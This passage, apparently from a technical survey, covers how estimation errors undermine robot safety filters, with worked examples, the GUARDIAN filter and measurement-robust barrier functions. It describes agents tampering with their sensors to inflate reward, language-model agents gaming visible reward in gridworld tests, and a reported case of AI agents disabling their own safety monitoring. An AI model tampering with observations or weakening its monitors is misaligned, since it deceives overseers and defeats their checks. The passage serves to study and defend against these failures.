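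The proof concerns a filter that, as a shortcut, evaluates the noise at the position it predicts. Corva leaves open whether the exact uncertainty behaves the same way. If the filter predicts a position of 0 but the robot is at 2, it assumes a noise variance of 1 instead of 5. It then reports a standard deviation of 0.82, while the root-mean-square error is 1.63. A safety margin based on the reported accuracy would be half as wide as intended.

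Accuracy can also depend on how hard the machine manoeuvres. In *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence*, Engelsman and Klein (2026) simulated a quadrotor drone flying a tilted figure of eight at increasing speeds. Its estimator uses a linear approximation of the drone's motion around the current estimate, and the error in this approximation grows roughly with the square of the estimation error. The study compared an ordinary controller with an "estimation-aware" one, which adjusts its commands when the estimator calculates that errors in different parts of the state have become correlated.

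| Speed | Position-estimate error, ordinary controller | Position-estimate error, estimation-aware controller | Distance from the course, ordinary controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.92 mm | 2.10 mm | 0.12 m |
| 3.27 m/s | 3.86 mm | 3.42 mm | 1.12 m |
| 4.91 m/s | 6.45 mm | 5.24 mm | 2.54 m |
| 7.82 m/s | 16.2 mm | 11.5 mm | 6.88 m |
| 10.64 m/s | 31.1 mm | 18.8 mm | 12.3 m |

Above about 5 metres per second, the ordinary controller's estimation error grows roughly with the square of the speed, so an error bound measured at 5 m/s would be about five times too small at 10.64 m/s. Changing only the controller cut the error at top speed by 40%, which confirms that control affects estimation here. But the two drones also flew different paths, so the comparison can't establish how much of the effect is strictly causal. The estimation error is tiny compared with the 12.3 metres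 by which the drone missed its course, so a safety check on the estimated position would have caught nearly all of that deviation.

A planner can use the same influence to improve its estimate, by slowing down or moving to where the sensor works well. Suppose vibration gives the wall robot's last reading a standard deviation of 4 centimetres for every metre per second of approach speed, and the robot stops where the estimated distance is 20 centimetres. The chance that it has already hit the wall is 0.6% at 2 metres per second and 16% at 5. If the robot is rewarded for speed alone, it will drive at 5. If the stopping rule instead requires 2.5 standard deviations of room and the reward is for stopping close to the wall, the robot has to stop 50 centimetres short at 5 metres per second but only 20 centimetres short at 2, so it slows down. With the same sensor, the objective determines whether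 the policy makes the estimate worse or better.

### When it pays not to look

A policy can also pass a safety check by not reducing its uncertainty. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a yard where an obstacle blocks the path with probability 0.10, and its safety check allows the crossing if the believed risk of collision is at most 0.15. The robot gets 10 points for a delivery and none for a crash. It loses 1 point for the time it takes to look first, and 4 points if it takes a detour around the yard.

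If the robot doesn't look, its believed risk is 0.10, so the filter allows the crossing. The robot crashes in 10% of runs, and its average reward is 9.0. If it looks with a perfect sensor, it takes the detour when there is an obstacle and never crashes, but its average reward is 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6. A planner that maximizes reward within the limit therefore crosses without looking.

The robot's belief is correct throughout, since an obstacle is there one time in ten. A correct belief keeps the crash rate of a single crossing below the 15% limit, but over a route of ten such yards, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

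Even a free look can lower the average reward. Suppose the free sensor is right 80% of the time. It signals an obstacle in 26% of runs, and the believed risk is then 0.08/0.26, or 0.31, so the filter forces a detour. Looking reduces crashes to 2% of runs, but the average reward is 8.76, below the 9.0 for driving blind. Without the limit, a free look could never lower the expected reward, because the planner could ignore the result. Here it would ignore the signal and cross, since crossing at a risk of 0.31 earns 6.9 on average and the detour earns 6. The limit forces it to take the detour instead, so it earns more on average by not looking.

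The limit discourages looking when the prior risk is below it but encourages looking when the prior risk is above it. If the probability of an obstacle is 0.20, for example, the filter blocks the crossing unless the robot looks. A clear reading from the 80% sensor lowers the believed risk to 0.06, which allows the robot to cross.

### Looking and driving on anyway

Planners often limit a plan's expected total cost, calculated before the robot sets off. In the standard version, the constrained partially observable Markov decision process, the planner keeps a belief about the hidden state and maximizes expected reward within that limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best plans under this rule can include deliberate violations.

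In an example from Ho and colleagues, a rover has to go through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 0.5 probability of being rocky, and rocks cause wheel damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" reading, which is above the limit, and 2 after a "clear" reading. Both readings are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5 at the start, which is within the limit. This plan is the best one in a simplified version of the problem, with a reward of 12 against 10 for the alternative. Half the time, the rover gets a "rocky" reading and enters tunnel A anyway, although tunnel B is safe. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

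Their remedy is to apply the limit again after every possible sequence of actions and observations:

expected cost so far + expected cost still to come ≤ limit.

After a "rocky" reading, the rover must take tunnel B. The researchers compared planners on six small simulated problems, counting a violation whenever the expected cost incurred so far went over the limit. A leading planner for the standard problem violated the limit in 36% to 75% of trials, and their new planner never did. In five of the problems, the new planner earned between 2% and 39% less reward than the leading one. In the sixth, the average reward was −1.69 for the leading planner and −5.75 for the new one. Replanning at every step under the standard rule still led to violations in five of the six problems. The new planner also searches more slowly, and on one problem with the limit set too high to matter, it found a plan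 worth 15 points while an ordinary planner found one worth 24.

The recursive rule stops the planner from ignoring observations that show high risk, but it doesn't stop the planner from acting without observing. A robot that crosses the yard without looking has only one belief, a risk of 0.10, which meets the limit. The rule can even make looking less attractive. Under the standard rule, the cave rover gains nothing by switching off its sensor, because its plan can disregard the reading. Under the recursive rule, a "rocky" reading rules out tunnel A, while a rover with no reading still has an expected cost of 5 and may enter.

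Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, also constrain later beliefs. They object that the usual limit on collision probability averages over future observations, so low risk under some observations can offset high risk under others. Their version requires that, with high probability over those observations, every belief along the way gives the safe states a probability of at least δ. With δ at 0.85, the blind robot at the edge of the yard still meets the constraint, because it believes the crossing is 90% safe.

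### Tampering with observations

A policy can do more than avoid a reading if its actions reach the sensor. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which draw an agent's actions, the variables in its world and its rewards as nodes joined by arrows. They include a variable Θ for how the relevant facts show up in the observation. Some variation in Θ is normal, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering means pushing Θ outside the range its designers intended. The diagram then contains the path

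action → Θ → observation → reward.

Such a path means that tampering may be useful to the agent. A diagram can rule tampering out but cannot establish it, because it shows only which influences are possible. In their illustration, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It earns the most by taping little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens until they cover its whole view, then going to the goal area.

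A safety filter adds a longer path:

action → Θ → estimate → what the filter allows → later actions → reward.

A system can benefit from a false estimate even if its reward depends only on the true state. Suppose a robot's speed cap is half its estimated distance per second. At a true distance of 2 metres, an accurate estimate gives a cap of 1 metre per second. If the robot tips its nose up and gets a reading of 12 metres, the cap rises to 6 metres per second. A robot rewarded only for real deliveries would still benefit from the false reading because it could drive faster.

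Everitt and colleagues note that when the agent and the reward use the same observation, tampering with it also deprives the agent of information it needs to do well, which discourages tampering. This disincentive disappears when they use different observations, which complicates the common engineering advice to give a safety filter its own sensor. A separate sensor is better if the policy can't affect it, but otherwise a shared sensor may be safer, because a robot that blocks the filter's separate camera can still navigate with its own.

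The best-known demonstration is a small game in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). An agent waters tomatoes, which dry out again, and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. One cell of the grid contains a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered while the agent stands there. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. The researchers tried two learning algorithms on their games. Both became good at earning visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores in games of this type.

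Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of the same games without training them on the games. In the tomato game, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it watered more tomatoes but ranked lower by visible reward. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal, so these numbers are not evidence that GPT-5-mini meant to deceive anyone. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on other games from the set, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened.

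### Do the remedies work?

Putting the sensor out of the policy's reach removes the arrow from action to Θ. For the wall robot, the sensor could be a camera on the ceiling. The scene needs protection as well as the camera, because a picture held in front of the camera fools it without anyone touching it. For software agents, the equivalent is a monitor that they have no permission to change. This separation can fail. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Even when the sensor is protected, the policy can still affect accuracy, since the robot can drive to a corner that the ceiling camera sees poorly.

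Rewarding information gain is a remedy for driving blind. Zhitnikov and Indelman describe a reward of the form (1 − λ) × task reward + λ × information gained. In the yard, a perfect look gains 0.325 nats, so looking earns a higher reward only if λ is above 0.55. The reward must also be for the right information. In one of Corva's examples, the noise in two coordinates varies from place to place, yet every place offers 0.55 nats. If one coordinate is the distance to the wall and the other is the position along it, some places are clearly better for safety, but the information reward doesn't favor them. The reward doesn't discourage tampering either, because a Gaussian filter calculates the information in a reading from the variances it assumes. A reading from the building behind the wall therefore counts for as much as one from the wall.

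Another remedy is an objective that doesn't reward the agent for changing a reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that a reward based on the full history of actions and observations can achieve this whenever some fixed policy reliably performs the task, because the reward can stop as soon as the agent departs from that policy. They note that a designer who knew the policy could install it directly. Their more practical proposal, which comes from earlier work by Bill Hibbard, bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that remembers taping a picture of a diamond to its lens does not believe a diamond is in the goal area, so it gets no reward for the picture.

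This works only if the agent judges future plans by its present model of the world, since otherwise it could gain by corrupting the model. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done. For the wall robot, the model must include the effect of acceleration on the laser. A planner with that model predicts that tipping the nose up does not move the wall. Without it, the robot takes the long reading as correct, and a policy trained by trial and error can learn to produce such readings. The filter must use the same beliefs, or a distorted reading could still change which actions it permits.

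Belief-based rewards don't make the robot look before it crosses the yard, because its belief is already accurate. A simpler change that works is to penalize a crash by more than 4 points on top of the lost delivery, so that looking with the perfect sensor earns more than driving blind. Another is to lower the limit on believed risk from 0.15 to 0.05, so that the filter no longer allows a blind crossing. The lower limit works only as long as the robot's prior is right. A robot that wrongly puts the chance of an obstacle at 0.04 would again cross without looking.

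## Attackers and rival agents that exploit the estimator

A vandal who hangs a mirror on the wall causes an estimation error on purpose. A case is adversarial when a second agent has goals that conflict with the designer's and knows something about how the robot forms or uses its estimate. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the forum post in which Garrabrant first described the four effects, gives the example of aspiring professional basketball players who lie about their height because they know that teams select for it.

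According to *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, such an agent can create an extremal effect, make a regressional effect worse or intervene causally. A vandal could create an extremal effect by blocking the open floor, so that the wall robot has to work at close range, where its rangefinder reads long. He could make a regressional effect worse by adding many similar stopping places, which gives the planner more readings that are favorable by chance to choose from. The mirror is an example of a causal intervention.

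The pedestrian who blocks the laser by stepping aside steers the system by accident. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists such accidental steering separately from adversarial misalignment and from input spoofing, which means feeding a system false data.

### Is a trained policy an adversary?

It is less clear whether the robot's own policy can count as the second agent. One reason to count it is that training can find the same errors as an attacker. Suppose a filter wrongly permits one approach in 10,000, and each of these approaches would raise the reward. A training run that tries 50,000 independent approaches has a 99.3% chance of hitting at least one, and it then reinforces what it found. An attacker who had studied the filter might need only one try, but the robot ends up exploiting the same kind of error. *Some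 Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes the adversarial category as extremely broad compared with the others and tries to subdivide it by considering what happens when someone delegates actions to an agent with a different goal. A policy trained on a task reward fits that description because its reward is not the safety margin.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy". By this definition, a policy that finds a false permission by trial and error shows an extremal or causal effect.

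An attacker can respond to a repair, while a trained policy stays the same until someone retrains it. A saboteur looks for the errors that do the most harm, whereas training leads a policy to exploit errors that raise its reward. The designer can therefore steer a policy away from harmful errors by penalizing crashes heavily enough, but has no such control over a saboteur. An attacker may also have access to cables and networks that the policy's actions never reach.

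Whether the estimator is exploited by the system's own policy or by an outside attacker makes little difference to an error bound. A bound that holds for every input the search could produce covers both, whatever either intends. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, since a better reward can fix a policy but has no effect on an outsider. Even this difference shrinks if the policy keeps training after deployment, because it then adapts to each repair, as an attacker does.

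### Why an average error rate says little

Suppose a network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images is badly wrong on 1% of ordinary images. That rate applies when nobody is selecting images to cause errors. An attacker who can choose the image will choose a bad one every time, which raises the error rate to 100%.

Small changes to an image can also add up to a large error. Take a very simple estimator that multiplies the brightness of each of 128 pixels by 0.5 metres and adds up the results. If each pixel's brightness changes by 0.021, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical error is

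0.021 × 0.5 × √128 = 0.12 metres.

If all the changes push the estimate the same way, the error is

0.021 × 0.5 × 128 = 1.34 metres,

which is 11 times as large. A test with random changes would practically never find this case, because the chance that all 128 go up is one in 2¹²⁸.

The same calculation shows why limiting the attacker's power restores a bound on the error. If no pixel can change by more than 0.021, no attack on this estimator can cause an error above 1.34 metres. This bound holds regardless of which changes are likely, as long as the attacker really is limited to 0.021 per pixel. That limit doesn't cover a sticker on the runway, which changes a few pixels by a lot, or a mirror, which changes the whole scene.

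### GUARDIAN

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, build a safety filter on a limit of this kind. A real network is not a simple sum, so the filter has to compute the bound afresh for each image. At every step it does the following:

1. It takes the camera image, which an attacker may have altered by up to ε per pixel. The unaltered image must be somewhere within ε of this one.
2. A verification program bounds the network's output over all the images within ε. The program, called CROWN, finds one linear function that is never above the network's output on these images and another that is never below it. Together they give a lowest and a highest estimate for each part of the state.
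3. The filter widens this range by the network's ordinary error, which the designers measured after training. The result is the uncertainty set, which contains the true state if both the limit ε and the ordinary error bound hold.
4. It checks the proposed action against the worst state in the set and the worst disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If the action passes, the filter permits it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action whose worst case is best.

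For example, the network might estimate that the aircraft is 8.0 metres from the centre line, while the images within ε give estimates from 7.4 to 8.9 metres. With an ordinary error of up to 0.3 metres, the true distance is between 7.1 and 9.2 metres, so the filter has to allow for a distance of 9.2 metres.

The check in step 4 uses a value function V from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. V(x) is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from state x onwards, if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. It satisfies

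V(x) = min( h(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ),

where u is the action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The first term is the margin now and the second is the smallest margin later. If V(x) is zero or positive, some way of acting keeps the system safe for ever. An action u passes the check if V(f(s, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every state s in the uncertainty set and every disturbance d.

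#### The taxiing test

Rober, Rose and How tested the filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which had to stay within 10 metres of the centre line. A flight simulator supplied images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.021. The attacked aircraft left the runway without a filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN when started from the same place. Each step took 0.032 seconds to compute, about a third of the 0.1 seconds between steering commands.

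The researchers then sampled 100,000 other paths that the aircraft might have been on, given the same images and steering commands. They drew random disturbances, and when a path left the uncertainty set, they moved it back in, since the images would have ruled out any position outside the set. All 100,000 paths stayed on the runway. These paths cover many possible true positions but only one attack, so the evidence for how the filter performs under other attacks comes mainly from the proof.

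Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, the uncertainty set extended past the edge. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which moved every position in the set in the safe direction. The set can extend past the edge while the aircraft is still on the runway, and the theorem guarantees safety only for the true state, by showing that if the true state has V ≥ 0 at one step, it also has V ≥ 0 at the next.

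#### What the proof assumes

Besides the limit on the attack, the theorem assumes that V is smooth near the edge of the region where V ≥ 0, and that any convex group of states near the edge has a shared safe direction of control. For such a group, steering further to one side never makes any of the states less safe.

The other assumption is that the uncertainty set is small enough. Whenever the filter intervenes, each state in the set must either be safe for one more step under any action or belong to a group of states near the edge that share a safe direction. The designers can check the shared direction in advance, but they can check the set's size only while the system runs, because the network is more sensitive to changes in some images than in others.

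The second assumption fails for an aircraft on a 20-metre-wide runway if its uncertainty set reaches both edges. Turning left would be safe if the aircraft were at the right edge but would take it off the runway if it were at the left edge, so no command is safe for every state in the set. In a one-dimensional test system with a safe range from about −1 to 1, the guarantee holds unless the set extends past both −0.99 and 0.99.

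The proof also covers only systems with a single control input, such as a rudder angle. If there is a shared safe direction, the filter's best command is at one end of the range, such as full right. Some command is safe for the true state, and full right is at least as far in the safe direction, so it is safe too. A system that steers and brakes at once has no single end of the range, so this argument fails. Rober and colleagues think the method may still work in practice with several inputs. They handled a vehicle with two inputs by splitting it into two single-input systems.

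That vehicle measured its distance to four landmarks, and the attack could change its measurements by up to 0.05. An ordinary reachability filter that treated the estimate as the true state did not keep the vehicle inside a 10-by-10-metre area, but GUARDIAN did in all twenty runs for each of two landmark layouts. One layout gave less information in some directions, which made the attack more effective there. The uncertainty set grew in those places, and the filter became more conservative.

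In the one-dimensional test, a change of 0.1 in the sensor reading shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit of the safe range and by about 0.02 near the upper limit. GUARDIAN let the system settle close to the upper limit but kept it farther from the lower one. A filter with one error bound for all states can't adjust its margin in this way, so it applied the same margin at both limits.

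GUARDIAN's main practical limit is the value function, which designers usually compute on a grid before deployment. With 100 grid points per dimension, a three-dimensional state needs a million points and a six-dimensional state needs a trillion. Rober and colleagues, in their paper on the Unitree Go2, group GUARDIAN with other filters that look for an action safe over the whole uncertainty set.

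### How injected error adds up

GUARDIAN estimates the state from the latest image or the latest few measurements. Many other estimators carry their estimate forward from step to step, so a small false push at each step can accumulate. Let the error start at zero and follow

e(k+1) = a·e(k) + δ,

where δ is the error added at each step and a is the share of the old error that remains. The solution is e(k) = δ(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a), or kδ when a = 1. With δ = 0.1:

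| a | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.0 | levels off at 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | grows by 0.1 per step |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 116 | grows by about 10% per step |

The error factor a is normally below 1 because measurements correct the estimate. The wall robot's Kalman filter, for example, multiplies its error by 0.78 at each step. But the correction works only if the readings carry information about the true distance. If an attacker controls the readings, a becomes the factor by which the system's own dynamics multiply the error. For the wall robot this factor is 1, so old errors never shrink.

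Estimators often have an alarm that sounds when a reading is too far from the estimator's prediction, and the size of δ then depends on how large a difference the alarm tolerates. Suppose the wall robot's alarm tolerates 60 centimetres. The filter's gain is 0.22, so each false reading can shift the estimate by up to 13.2 centimetres without setting off the alarm. After 50 steps, the error could be 6.6 metres.

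*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) gives the exact conditions under which undetected false data can cause unbounded error in a linear system with a Kalman filter. The system must have at least one direction of motion in which errors don't die out by themselves, which includes the case a = 1. That direction must be visible only through the compromised sensors, and false data must be able to push the error along it. A designer can therefore prevent unbounded error by using trustworthy sensors that together register every direction in which errors don't die out.

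*Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2020) studies estimators that recompute the state from a short window of readings without using earlier estimates. If the window is too short and the alarm checks each window separately, false data can cause unbounded error even in a stable system. A longer window removes this weakness, and so does an alarm that also checks whether each estimate follows from the previous one.

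Even when the error under attack has a bound, that bound can be far larger than in normal operation. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stable system whose error normally stays below 1.22 but can reach a bound of 19.37 when all its sensors deliver false data. In a simulation of a safety filter on this system, the true state ended up well outside the safe set when the filter's margin was based on 1.22. A margin based on 19.37 kept the state safe, but the system had to stay much further from the boundary.

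A stricter alarm gives only limited protection. In this example, the bound under attack is about 5.0 plus 8.36 times the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold by a quarter, which Stafström and colleagues found often causes few extra false alarms, reduces the bound from 19.37 to about 15.8. Even a threshold of zero would leave a bound of 5.0, four times the normal one, because an estimator without true readings can't correct for ordinary disturbances. The researchers also designed estimators that rely less on measurements. In 100 randomly generated systems, these brought the bound under attack closer to the normal bound, though the normal bound was typically larger than with a Kalman filter. For an unstable system, they recommend a local controller that stabilizes it without depending on the attacked network.

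### Authenticated measurements

A sensor can attach a message authentication code, a tag computed from the message and a secret key, so that the receiver can check that nobody altered the message on the way. Authenticating every message is often impractical. For instance, a message on the basic version of CAN, a network common in cars, can carry only 64 bits of data.

Authenticating only some of the readings can be enough to limit the error an attacker causes. An authenticated reading reflects the true state, so it triggers the alarm if a large error has built up. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to keep the error small at each authenticated reading, even if he knows when it will come. If every tenth reading of the wall robot is authenticated, the error can be at most 60 centimetres at that reading without triggering the alarm, and it can grow by at most 13 centimetres per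 step afterwards. Ignoring ordinary noise, it stays below 2 metres.

Jovanov and Pajic prove that authenticating sensor messages at bounded intervals keeps the expected estimation error bounded, even if the attacker can alter all the unauthenticated messages. Some systems need several authenticated steps in a row, but never more than the number of directions in which errors persist. In a simulated vehicle that took 100 readings per second, they set a limit of 0.7 on the combined error in position and speed (0.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second). Without authentication, undetected false data could push the error past the limit in 4 steps. Authenticating every 30th reading, or under 3.4% of messages, kept the error within the limit, but authenticating every 35th did not.

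Khazraei and Pajic prove a similar result for estimators that use a window of readings, except when the window is too short and the alarm checks each window separately. In that case, a single false reading can cause an arbitrarily large error, so the system needs authentication at every step.

Authentication protects a sensor's message from tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the measurement in the message is correct. If a vandal puts a mirror in front of a laser rangefinder, the sensor measures the reflected path and sends an authentic message with the wrong distance.

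### A rival that moves where nobody is looking

An agent can also exploit an estimator without altering any data. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) studies a game in which a defender moves along the top row of an 11-by-11 grid while an intruder tries to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. At each step, the defender chooses to measure either the intruder's horizontal or vertical position, and each sensor is right 70% of the time. The defender's score is minus the distance between them when the intruder arrives, discounted by 1% per step.

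The defender picks the sensor that most reduces its uncertainty about the states where a wrong move would do the most harm. It predicts the intruder's moves by assuming that the intruder plays the best strategy against a defender who sees everything. Such an intruder makes no sideways moves early on, because the defender would have time to follow. The defender therefore measures vertical position in the early steps.

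| Situation | Defender's average score |
| --- | --- |
| Both players see everything | −0.894 |
| Limited sensors, intruder plays as assumed | −0.958 |
| Limited sensors, intruder exploits the defender's beliefs | −2.876 |

The limited sensors reduce the defender's performance very little while its assumption about the intruder is true. When the intruder moves sideways early, the defender doesn't see it, and the final distance rises from about one cell to about three. A test against the expected intruder would have shown almost none of this loss.

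Later in the game the defender measures horizontal position, but at first the correct readings hardly change its belief. It is so sure the intruder is near the middle that it treats them as noise. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two possible places and the defender gives a 1% chance that the intruder has moved. One reading that is right 70% of the time raises this to only 2.3%, and it takes six such readings in a row to raise it above 50%.

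Karabag and colleagues also generated 100 random games with ten sensors each. The rival did better by exploiting the defender's beliefs however the defender chose its sensors, including at random. The rival has a large advantage in this study because it knows everything the defender has observed and the defender never questions its assumption about the rival. The random games suggest that looking in unexpected places isn't enough if the defender still interprets what it sees through the wrong model. The defender may do better by giving unexpected behaviour a higher probability from the start. In the two-place example, if the defender starts with a 10% chance that the intruder has moved, three readings raise that chance above one half.

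## Choosing a safety margin for estimation error

The simplest protection against a wrong estimate is to subtract the largest expected error before computing the speed limit. Suppose the wall robot's cap is now α = 1 per second and its error is at most δ = 0.3 metres. At an estimated distance of 2 metres, the limit falls from 2.0 to 1.7 metres per second. A robot that drives as fast as this limit allows comes to rest where the estimated distance equals δ, so its true distance is then

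d = δ − e.

If the error is exactly 0.3 metres, the robot stops at the wall. If the estimate is correct, it stops 0.3 metres short because of the margin. If the error is 0.5 metres, the robot ends up 0.2 metres past the wall.

This formula depends only on the size of the error, not its cause. The margin works against a lucky reading, a poorly calibrated sensor, a tipped nose or a mirror as long as the error stays within 0.3 metres, and fails when the error is larger. A designer therefore needs an error bound that still holds under optimization, and a way to turn that bound into a limit on the robot's actions. Turning the bound into a limit takes one subtraction for the wall, but more work when the same action affects the margin differently in different states.

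### From an error bound to a stricter condition

Dean and colleagues do this with a measurement-robust CBF (MR-CBF). In many systems, the rate of change of the margin h has one part that doesn't depend on the action u and another part proportional to it. Let b(x) be the effect of one unit of action on that rate. Let a(x) be the part that doesn't depend on the action, plus the allowance α(h(x)) from the CBF condition. The condition then becomes

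a(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0.

The controller can evaluate a and b only at the estimate x̂. Suppose that a changes by at most L_a per unit of change in the state, and b by at most L_b. These two numbers are Lipschitz constants. If the true state is within δ of the estimate, then a(x) is at least a(x̂) − L_a·δ, and b(x)u is at least b(x̂)u − L_b·δ·|u|. The condition therefore holds at the true state whenever

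a(x̂) + b(x̂)u − L_a·δ − L_b·δ·|u| ≥ 0.

In the wall example, u is the speed of approach, a = αd, and b = −1 everywhere, so L_a = α and L_b = 0. The condition reduces to u ≤ α(d̂ − δ), which gives the same limit of 1.7 metres per second as before.

Larger actions require a larger allowance for estimation error because of the term L_b·δ·|u|. When an action's effect on the margin is uncertain, doubling the action doubles the uncertainty about its result. Suppose a(x̂) = −1, so the system must act to stay safe, and let b(x̂) = 1, L_a = 1 and L_b = 2.

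| Error bound δ | Smallest action that meets the condition |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | none |

At δ = 0.5, each unit of action adds 1 to the left side and 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the required margin, so acting no longer helps. In general, a valid action exists only if δ is below |b(x̂)|/L_b, where acting helps, or at most a(x̂)/L_a, where the system is safe without acting. A motor with a maximum output of 5 would run out of valid actions before δ reached 0.4.

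Dean and colleagues also give a version of these limits that a designer can check in advance over the true states. This version halves both limits because the estimate may be δ away from the true state. When no action satisfies the condition, they let the controller violate it at a heavy penalty. The controller then always returns an action, but its guarantee no longer fully holds.

Their 2020 simulation tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing machine. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt angle, a standard filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the MR-CBF kept it inside. The same happened when a learned estimator computed the position and tilt from camera images. In that run the estimation error reached 0.201, slightly above the filter's assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The researchers also estimated the Lipschitz constants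 from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid. This never overestimates the constants, but it can underestimate them because the function may be steeper between grid points.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, ran the first hardware test, which closely resembles the wall example. They drove a real Segway towards a wall of boxes at 1 metre per second and computed its position from an onboard camera. They set the error bound at 0.4 metres, using motion-capture data as the true position. With a filter that had no margin for error, the estimated position stayed safe while the true position crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds. With the MR-CBF, both positions stayed safe. Because the error bound came from test drives, it covers only the conditions of those drives.

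### Margins that do not need an error bound

An MR-CBF cannot be built without δ. The robust CBF (R-CBF) of Nanayakkara and colleagues can. It requires

a(x̂) + b(x̂)u ≥ γ₁|b(x̂)| + γ₂b(x̂)²,

where the designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. Let D be the size of the disturbance that the wrong estimate adds to the action. If D is at most γ₁, the original safe set stays invariant. If D is larger, the system may leave the safe set, but when the allowance is α times h, the true margin cannot fall below −(D − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂).

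For the wall, γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.1 metres per second give the same speed limit as an error bound of 0.3 metres. An error of 0.5 metres amounts to a disturbance of 0.5 metres per second. The formula then bounds the overrun at 0.3²/0.4 = 0.225 metres, slightly more than the actual 0.2 metres. The R-CBF therefore still gives a weaker guarantee when the error exceeds its threshold, but the designer must know the maximum error to calculate the maximum overrun.

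If the actions have no size limit, the R-CBF also exists whenever an ordinary CBF does, while an MR-CBF may not exist. In one simulation by Nanayakkara and colleagues, the system started slightly outside the safe set. Once the estimation error passed a certain size, the state grew without limit under the MR-CBF but stayed bounded under the R-CBF.

Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ don't always make the system safer. They can make the controller so sensitive that a small estimation error produces a large change in the action, which increases D. They also restrict the system when the error is small. In a simulated corridor, a robot with both values set to 2 and an error level of 0.1 stayed near the centre line and did not try to follow its planned path.

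In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust the two values while the robot drives. Their R-CBF-QP method (the QP is the quadratic program that picks the action) samples states within the error bound of the current estimate and computes how much the filter's action would differ between them. It then picks the values that minimize the possible overrun. This method again needs an error bound, and its samples may miss the state where the action differs most.

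The experiment used a tracked robot on a raised concrete platform with two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from cameras and an inertial sensor, with an error that varied over time. R-CBF-QP kept the robot safe. Fixed values of γ₁ and γ₂ also kept it safe, but it braked earlier and strayed further from its path. With both values at zero, it fell off the platform after 24 seconds. Another version made the values depend on the margin h but not on the current error bound. This version stayed safe in simulation, where the error bound was constant, but violated the safety limit on the real robot.

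### One action for every possible state

The filters described so far evaluate the condition at x̂ and tighten it. A set-based filter instead searches for one action that satisfies the condition at every state in the uncertainty set. This can be less conservative, because an MR-CBF combines the worst a with the worst change in b, even if no single state has both.

*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a one-dimensional state that is safe between −1 and 1. The estimate is 1 and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At 0.95, a is 0.46 and b is −0.19. At 1.05, a is −0.10 and b is 0.22. If the filter treats a and b as separate unknowns, it has to allow for a = −0.10 together with either sign of b, and no action works. But at 1.05, where a is negative, b is positive, so a positive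 action helps. At 0.95, where a positive action hurts, a is large enough to offset the harm. The action u = 2 therefore satisfies the condition at every state in the range, even though the MR-CBF has no valid action here.

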